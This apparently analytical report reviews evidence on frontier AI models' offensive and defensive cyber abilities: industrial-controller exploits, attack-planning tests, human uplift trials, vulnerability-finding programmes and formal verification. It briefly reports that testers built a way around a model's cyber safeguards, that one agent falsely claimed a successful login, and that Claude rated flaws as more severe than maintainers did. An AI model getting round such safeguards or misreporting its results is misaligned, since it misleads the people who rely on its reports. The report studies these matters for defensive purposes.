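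Claude Sonnet 4.6 misread the code in one session and wrote an exploit that didn't work, but it then confirmed the flaw and crashed the controller. Taking control was much harder. Claude followed false leads for so long that several sessions reached the limit of the text it could process. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was, and told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware. Opus worked out that the controller was erasing the attacker's code before it could run, and found a way round that. After that, it took 12 minutes to get from a harmless test program to two programs that sent messages from the controller across the network.

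The session for this last stage lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout accepted that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, so the model's uplift for this expert on this task was apparently negative. This is one case, and the researchers did not time anyone working without the model, but it illustrates that a model can complete a task without making it easier for the person using it.

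The researchers next asked Claude to turn the exploit into a program for controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts wrote to the device's permanent memory and accidentally left the device unusable for good. An attacker seeking quiet, lasting access would have failed at that point, though the same error would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to disable the device.

The result probably no longer reflects what models can do. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits for Firefox, so a newer model might need much less help with a controller. The cost is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an attacker pays it only once for each type of controller, and the finished exploit should then work on every unit with the same firmware.

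### Chips

There is even less evidence about chips. None of the tests in this section requires a model to find flaws in a processor, so a high score on any of them is almost no evidence of whether a model could do so. This gap is serious because a processor flaw can affect nearly every kind of government and private computer. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, made public in January 2018, affected most computers then in use, and chip makers had to redesign later processors to fully address them.

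A model could look for such flaws by searching a chip's design code or by experimenting on the finished chip. Engineers write the design code before the chip is manufactured, and a model with access to it could search for mistakes as it would in a browser's code. Chip makers keep most of this code secret, so they can search it but most attackers can't. An outsider has to experiment on a finished chip, for example by measuring tiny differences in how long operations take. A useful test would have to measure the two abilities separately, because searching the code mainly helps defenders, while anyone who buys a chip can experiment on it.

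### Access, a changed value, and damage

In October 2026, Booz Allen reported that frontier models had met every goal in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They moved a robot arm within minutes, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. But the summary of Daws' *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (2026) gives 16 minutes as the time for both breaching control networks and manipulating equipment.

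Breaking a machine takes much more than getting into the control network. Reports of tests on industrial control systems often treat three outcomes as one, even though they would affect a water utility very differently.

| Outcome | At the water utility | What the attacker needs | What recovery involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the control network | The intruder can send commands to the pump controllers | A route from the office network | Removing the intruder and checking every controller |
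| A changed process value | A pump runs too fast, or a tank fills past its usual level | Knowledge of which command does what | Resetting the value, perhaps running the pumps by hand for a while |
| Lasting physical damage | A motor burns out or a pipe bursts | A harmful state that lasts long enough, despite alarms and safety devices | Replacing equipment, which can take months |

Moving the robot arm belongs in the middle row. It is stronger evidence than access alone, because the model had to find a command that the equipment would carry out. But a robot arm is built to move, so moving one does not show that a model could make a machine exceed its safe limits. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it may have a commercial interest in the results. Eight scenarios in one laboratory also can't show how often such attacks would work in plants with other equipment.

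### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attacker has to get through ordinary office systems before reaching the controls. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, and so did GPT-5.5, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. Both got stuck in the office systems. AISI warned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model never reached them.

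AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but the three successes show that the model could handle both the office and industrial steps, at least in a simulation without active defenders. Results on Zero Energy show that models have since become much better at attacking office networks, so the steps that stopped earlier models would probably stop the newest ones less often.

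A single completion rate does not separate a model's skill with office networks from its skill with industrial controls. Evaluators could measure the industrial part directly by starting some runs inside the control network. The results would also be more useful to a utility. If models fail mainly in the office network, the utility should spend on separating the two networks. If they fail at the controls, the unusual design of its plant is giving it some protection, which may not last.

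### Plans for attacking power and water systems

The security company Frenos studied whether models can plan an attack on an industrial system. It gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to put together the steps needed to reach a particular goal. Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

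| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and the margin of error on a score of 36% would be about six percentage points. It is less clear why an open-weight model beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. Perhaps planning industrial attacks requires specialised knowledge that some strong models lack. The frontier models may also have refused some requests, and if Frenos counted refusals as failures, their scores partly measure their safeguards. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or find out whether the three best ones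 are available to the public.

A 90% score does not mean a 90% chance of disrupting a water system, because the models wrote plans without carrying them out and already had information that a real attacker might spend weeks collecting. A criminal with the open-weight model could cheaply generate ten plans, and if each had a 36% chance of being good, three or four would be good on average. But the criminal might not be able to tell which without trying them on the plant, where a failed attempt could alert the engineers.

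Harry Thomas, the chief technology officer of Frenos, said, however, that the researchers had used a fairly simple scaffold and a better one could have improved the scores. Models can also help after the planning stage. Paul Shaver of Armadin told Sabin that AI agents could already explore industrial networks without necessarily triggering alerts. If so, an attacker could use a model to check a plan against the real plant before sending any command that changes anything there.

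### Testing for physical damage

Lasting damage matters most to the public, but these tests provide the least evidence about it. Forescout's test destroyed only one piece of equipment, the controller, and did so by mistake. In a plant, the result would depend on what the pump did after its controller failed. If the pump stopped, the town might have enough water in its tanks to last until an engineer installed a spare controller.

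Safety systems are the main reason a changed value doesn't automatically lead to damage. A pressure-relief valve works by a spring, so the controller can't stop it from opening. But other safety systems are computers, which an attacker may be able to reach. In earlier research, Forescout worked out how an attacker could use the same file-transfer flaw to override a movable bridge's safety system. That work took human researchers a great deal of expertise. Testing whether a model could do it alone would be much more informative about physical damage than another test of access.

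Evaluators could run such a test without breaking anything. PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* describes platforms at a US national laboratory that combine real control equipment with scaled-down versions of physical processes found in American infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and companies already use them for training and research. On a platform like this, a model could try to raise the pressure in a physical system while real safety devices acted to limit it. Evaluators could stop the run before anything broke, and engineers could then estimate what would have happened to full-sized equipment.

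## Comparisons with human experts and trials of people using models

A model's success rate on hacking tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. Evaluators make two kinds of comparison. In an expert comparison, a model and human professionals attempt the same task separately. In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to a randomly chosen group of people and compare their results with those of people working without one.

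Comparing a model's success rate with that of experts does not measure uplift, which is how much using the model improves people's results. Suppose a model alone solves 40% of the tasks and a group of experts solves 60%. Together they could solve anywhere from 60% of the tasks, if the model solves only tasks that the experts could already solve, to all of them, if it solves exactly the tasks the experts fail.

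### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Several AI agents searched the same networks, including ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models working in parallel, and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it.

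The researchers ran one version of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 throughout and another with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each valid finding points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit.

| | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
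| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 of 7.1 | 61.2 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |

The mixed version beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. The cheap version, which cost $18 an hour, did much worse. The $60 an hour for professionals is based on an average US salary, and a security firm would probably charge more. The agents' costs do not include the researcher who watched every session in case it had to be stopped.

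ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The GPT-5 version submitted 11, of which four were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in to a device with a default password, but the device had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed.

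The agents and the professionals found partly different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS missed this method because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. But none of the professionals broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that their browsers could not open its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with text commands.

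The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had more trouble noticing these flaws than exploiting them. If so, an expert who can give a model such hints may get much better results than the model's solo score suggests.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had only about ten working hours, whereas most such tests last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people were too few for reliable statistical tests. The results also depended heavily on the scaffold, with GPT-5 outscoring half of the professionals when run in ARTEMIS but only two when run in OpenAI's Codex. All the models date from 2025, so the study provides little evidence of how today's models would rank.

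### How long an expert would take

Evaluators can measure once how long experts need for each task, instead of running a contest for every new model. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task that it thought could take an expert about 12 hours. Digital Today reported that the model solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, which is about seventy times faster than that estimate.

The expert's time is much less certain than the model's, which is exact. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If the expert's true time were between 6 and 20 hours, the model would be 35 to 115 times faster. A specialist in this kind of program would also probably need less time than a good generalist.

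Estimates of how much expert time an attack would take can change considerably. AISI first estimated that the whole attack on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would take 14 hours of expert work, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

Errors of this size matter less for the trend than for any single comparison. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Raising every expert time by a factor of 1.43, as from 14 to 20, would add about half a doubling (log₂ 1.43). Models would then have reached each milestone about two and a half months earlier, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because AISI has so few timings for its longest tasks.

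A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, with ten security professionals and 291 tasks, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so the task lengths aren't comparable, but the pace is roughly the same in both studies.

A large speed advantage on one task doesn't carry over to others. Claude was probably slower than a human expert when Forescout had it adapt an exploit to a new industrial controller.

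### Why uplift trials use random assignment

Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is misleading, because the two groups may differ in skill. In a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The agents may have helped these teams, but strong teams may also have been more likely to use agents. Randomly assigning who gets a model addresses this problem by making the groups equally skilled on average.

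*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure uplift, tested Meta's Llama 3 405B model with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in attacking systems. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only a search engine, then an hour on a similar one with the model. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole challenge.

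Everyone used the model second, so practice from the first hour could have made it look more useful than it was. Some volunteers may have been short of time in the second hour, which would have made it look less useful. The study is mainly of historical interest because the model only answered questions in a chat window and is now more than two years old.

### The RAND trial

UK AISI commissioned the most informative trial so far from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 157 people into two halves, one with AI and one without. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. They had eight hours for challenges that formed three attack chains, covering work across a network, exploiting an operating system, and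 finding and exploiting flaws. The AI group used leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The trial did not clearly show that access to AI helped participants complete whole attacks. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

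An uplift of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Suppose that 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and that 48% and 30% of them complete the attack (the group sizes and rates are invented). The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/40 + 0.30 × 0.70/40) ≈ 0.21

The true uplift could then plausibly be anything from −3 to 39 points. Researchers would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point uplift at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 190 in each group. The RAND result is therefore weak evidence that 2025 models gave novices no help.

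The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave the novices basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their work equally at every step. Among people who finished a challenge, those with AI were faster than those without it, by a factor of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants. These ratios may understate the benefit. If AI allowed some weak novices who would otherwise have given up to finish, they probably finished slowly and lowered the AI group's average speed.

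Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore probably understates what criminals could do with a way around the safeguards. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in their test. OpenAI later updated its safeguards.

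Models can also help people defend systems. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 34 people look for phishing emails and 24 look for signs of network intrusion. Working with a model, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also did better when they went back to working alone, so some of the benefit may have come from learning. Because the study was small, it is better evidence that models can help non-experts than of how much they help.

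### Volunteers, attackers and ageing results

Keeping a control group away from AI is hard. Its members can use a chatbot on their own phones, and search engines may show AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), guidance for trials on chemical and biological risks, warns about both problems, which apply equally to hacking trials. If AI raises success by 20 percentage points but 30% of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit, the trial will measure an uplift of only 14 points.

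The same guidance recommends paying participants so that they are about as motivated as the people in the threat model. A volunteer may give up after an afternoon, while a criminal who expects a ransom may keep trying for a month. A short trial could therefore miss much of the uplift if a model mainly helps people get past obstacles that take days. It could also exaggerate the uplift if a determined attacker would eventually have learned the same things without a model.

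The results also go out of date quickly. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published it at the end of May. Less than a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the same challenges. The researchers gave each challenge directly to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for all of them.

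No novices took part in the retest, so it did not measure uplift. One model also used an earlier model's progress on a target, which reduced the time and money it needed. But such leftover progress would need to have a very large effect to explain why an agent completed the harder attacks in less than an hour when almost nobody using a chatbot had completed them in eight.

### When an agent can attack alone

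If an agent can complete an attack by itself, a novice does not need to know how the attack works. They only have to obtain the agent, get past any safeguards, give it a target and let it run. An agent's success without help is therefore strong evidence that a novice could succeed on the same task, and it costs far less to collect than a trial with 157 people. A trial with novices could still show how many would fail at these simpler steps.

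An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that people are safe from it. When given hints, ARTEMIS found flaws it had missed without them, and an expert could supply such hints. Experts still seem to have something to add, since Help Net Security reported that the best human team in the Hack The Box contest solved more challenges than the best AI team. An intelligence service would probably use both its staff and an agent, so a test of either one alone would understate what the service could do.

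The older design, which compares a group using AI with a group working without it, can't separate the person's contribution from the agent's. Suppose experts working alone succeed in 20% of attacks, an agent working alone succeeds in 50%, and experts directing the agent succeed in 80%. A two-group trial would measure an uplift of 60 percentage points. Adding runs in which the agent works alone would show that 30 of those points are available to anyone who can use the agent, while the other 30 depend on having an expert.

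It is also becoming harder to distinguish using a model as a tool from handing it the job. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 players through a live 24-hour contest and found that they delegated more and more of the work to the AI as the contest went on. Researchers who record only who had access to a model would miss this change, so they also need to record how much of the work each person delegated.

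The control group has to change too. To measure what a new release adds to the open-weight models that attackers already have, researchers could randomly assign people to use either the new model or the best open-weight one. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller than in a comparison with no AI, so the trial would need even more participants.

Human skill probably matters most on networks with active defenders, where an attacker has to judge what will raise suspicion and when to stop. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing agents against defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

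## Tests of what models do for defenders

A defender has to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose the water utility's gateway has ten flaws, and a model has a 60% chance of finding each one independently. An attacker using the model would almost certainly find at least one flaw, since the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 10,000. A defender using the same model would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all ten. These odds are too pessimistic for the defender if copies of a model tend to find the same flaws, because a defender who searched first would have fixed most of what the attacker's copy could find.

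Defenders also have work that attackers can skip, and a score for writing exploits doesn't measure how well a model does it. A defender may spend a day finding out that a report of a vulnerability is false, while an attacker loses only a few minutes on a failed attempt. If a report is true, the defender has to repair the product without breaking it, get customers to install the repair, and watch for intruders in the meantime.

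| Job | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Share of known flaws that the model finds | Flaws planted for a test may be easier to find than real ones |
| Sorting true reports from false | Share of reports that experts confirm, and the hours they spend | Experts may check the most promising reports first |
| Writing a patch | Whether the exploit stops working and the program still passes its tests | The patch may block one exploit but leave the flaw in place |
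| Installing it | Share of affected machines running the fixed version after, say, 30 days | Nobody counts machines whose owners have forgotten them |
| Detecting intruders | Share of intrusions noticed, time taken, and false alarms per day | Testers may make more noise than real intruders |

False alarms matter in detection because intrusions are rare. Suppose an intruder causes five of the 100,000 events that the utility's computers record in a day. A detector that flags 99% of the intruder's events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 105 alarms, of which five would be real, and the part-time engineer might soon stop reading them.

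### Finding and patching in contests and benchmarks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of automated repair so far. Seven teams reached the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, each with a system that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

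These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems dealt with it, so an organisation running one system should expect lower numbers. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the six real flaws in C programs was patched. Six flaws are too few to conclude that C is harder for these systems, especially since they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

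DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per task. It counted any single success as a task, whether an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct judgement on a bug report, or a group of these that belong together. The cost per patched flaw was much higher, at about $6,600, because the seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models and patched 54 flaws, planted and real. A single team would have paid less, since the seven often duplicated each other's work.

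After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important software, and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

*BountyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, scored AI agents on attack and defence using the same software. It covered 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. An agent had up to three attempts to find a flaw without being told where it was, to exploit a flaw it had been told about, or to patch one. The agent that exploited the most flaws, built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 67.5% of them and patched 60%. OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, exploited only 47.5% but patched 90%, so choosing between the two by exploit score would have meant picking the worse patching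 tool.

Codex was also the best at finding flaws, but it succeeded on only 12.5% of those tasks. Patching was probably easier because the agent already knew what was wrong. The models are now well over a year old, and finding flaws has since become much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks. This shows that companies accept AI-written patches in large numbers. But Anthropic did not report how many proposed patches the customers rejected, so that figure can't be compared with a 90% success rate.

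### Searching government systems

For two weeks, UK AISI engineers used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (unsafe settings) in a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The engineers assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

The engineers tried three methods. They had a coding agent read the source code, let an agent attack the platform by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Reading the code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it took the most human time overall because many of the reported problems were less serious than the model's ratings or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which.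 Some were deliberate compromises, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest.

In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, both of the other methods found a real misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The attack took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. These methods needed less checking afterwards, probably because an agent that carries out an attack has shown that the flaw is exploitable.

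The exercise also tested detection. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did. A more advanced one flagged some of their actions, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. An organisation with only the basic system might therefore have missed such an attack.

AISI did not name the models or publish the number of true findings, false findings or hours worked. The study is good evidence that a model can find a serious flaw in a defended system for little money, but other organisations can't use it to work out how many engineers to set aside.

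In a larger British pilot, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with a government department, held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to scan the government's public code. Over a month, nine organisations recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, according to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. They repaired all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

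One finding concerned a repository behind an important digital service. The repository ran automatic jobs when people commented on proposed code changes, and one job treated part of the comment as a command. Any outsider could therefore have run code on the machine running the job, and perhaps stolen the keys the job used to change the repository.

Tokens cost about £32 per finding, but labour probably cost more. If an engineer paid £50 an hour spent two hours on each finding, labour would cost about £41,000, three times the price of the tokens. Checking false reports would add to that cost, but the centre did not publish how many there were. The teams already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place.

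The centre named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress but did not list the models its teams used. It concluded that which model a team used mattered less than how the team used it. One team passed each repository through six agents in turn, each questioning the previous agent's work. A person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the results.

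### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. About 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software used it to search their own code. Anthropic reported that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

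Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It published these counts on 22 May for the flaws in the two highest grades:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those checked, real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

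Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, some of which they had asked to receive unchecked. The share was lower for flaws of all severities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted at the time that Anthropic's public dashboard showed 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, as patched, across 281 projects.

Many of the reports were only weeks old in May, so it made sense that few had been fixed. By September the share should have been much higher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 2,736 entries in the project's public ledger, of which Anthropic had reported about 2,500 to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed either 8% or 17% of the reports they received, depending on which count is right.

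Garrity, whose employer sells a rival way of deciding which flaws to fix first, also doubts that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. But the 245 withdrawn entries are only 9% of the ledger, about what a 91% rate of true findings would produce. That share could still change, because maintainers have yet to judge most of the entries. The results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where only one of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported turned out to be a vulnerability.

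The ledger is stronger evidence that Claude exaggerates severity. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic's contractors agreed with Claude's ratings far more often, but Anthropic had sent them the flaws that seemed most severe first. A maintainer who handled reports in the order of Claude's ratings would spend much of their time on flaws that could wait.

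The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The ledger has since met part of the first objection, although its totals don't match the dashboard's. The British pilot supports the second, as it found that many models scan code about equally well. But Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

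In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic said in its announcement, also titled *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

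Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a specified kind, which a search can't do no matter how many flaws it finds. It starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the code always obeys the specification.

The flaw in Forescout's industrial controller let an overlong username overwrite memory. A specification might require the program never to write outside the space set aside for the name. Nobody could prove that the faulty code meets this requirement, because it doesn't. If a programmer adds a check that rejects long names, the proof has two cases. Either the name is too long and the program writes nothing, or the name fits and every byte lands inside the space. These cases cover every possible name, including those nobody would think to test.

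In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned the tests for 239 entry points into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program had to finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

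Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked every step. This checking largely removes the problem AISI's engineers had with false reports. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a model's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads a common file format.

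The guarantee covers only the libraries' chosen entry points, in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. OpenNET notes that it leaves out problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when real hardware malfunctions. The proof also does not cover the same libraries compiled for x86 chips, which most office computers and servers use, because compiling for x86 produces a different program. Work on x86 proofs is under way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes one that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux.

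A program can also be insecure without ever crashing, like the utility's gateway or Log4j. Specialists call such flaws logic bugs, because the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find them and reports that the simplest worked best. This is also a search, so it can't guarantee that no bugs remain.

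To prove that a program has no logic bug, someone has to write down the rule it must follow, and it is easy to write one that covers less than it seems to. The blogger kirancodes quotes the main theorem about a verified compression program: if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back. But an attacker would send a file that the program had never compressed, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

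Google researchers proved more ambitious rules in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). They verified the library behind the Signal messaging app, in unmodified machine code for the type of chip used in most phones. Among other things, they proved that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. The checker verifies the proof, but people have to trust the specifications and descriptions, and a mistake in them could make the result worthless.

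*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that experts spend more of their time on specifications as proofs take less work to produce. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues divided the work this way for parts of a compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, and people made the final decisions about what the proofs had to show. Buyers should also ask which parts of a "verified" product have proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verification, though the two firms are in a bitter dispute about the report.

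### Maintainers and slow installers

Volunteers write many of the patches that other people depend on, and AI has greatly increased their workload. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports when Glasswing began. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, a volunteer fixing one flaw at a time could fix six in the 90 days that finders usually wait before publishing. If ten reports arrived together, four flaws might become public without a patch.

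Companies that repair their own code avoid much of this. Anthropic gives that as a main reason its business customers patched so much faster than open-source projects. The two British searches had the same advantage, because government engineers could repair the systems they had searched without persuading thousands of outside users to install a fix.

Most patches have to be installed by operators outside the organization that wrote them. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner, and then has to find a time when no patient needs the machine. A water utility has to stop a pump. Automated discovery of flaws can leave these operators more exposed at first, because attackers can study each published patch to learn what flaw it fixes. Suppose makers publish 100 patches a year for the utility's equipment, spread evenly, and the utility installs them all once a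 year. Each patch waits six months on average, so the utility is exposed to an average of 50 publicly known flaws at a time. If models raise the number of patches to 500 a year, that average rises to 250. To get back to 50, the utility would have to update five times a year.

The number of updates matters more to the engineer who installs them than the number of flaws they fix. Palo Alto Networks, which makes network gateways, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release after it began using Mythos Preview. Installing that release takes about as long as installing any other. Vendors can therefore help small operators by combining fixes into a few well-tested updates, although they need to release urgent fixes sooner.

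None of these trials measured how many affected machines went on to run a repaired version. CSIS concluded in 2026 that the best results for AI in defence still came from pilots and controlled settings, and it called for money and technical help for the organisations least able to defend themselves. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also recommends that anyone who pays for verified code plan from the start how users will adopt it.

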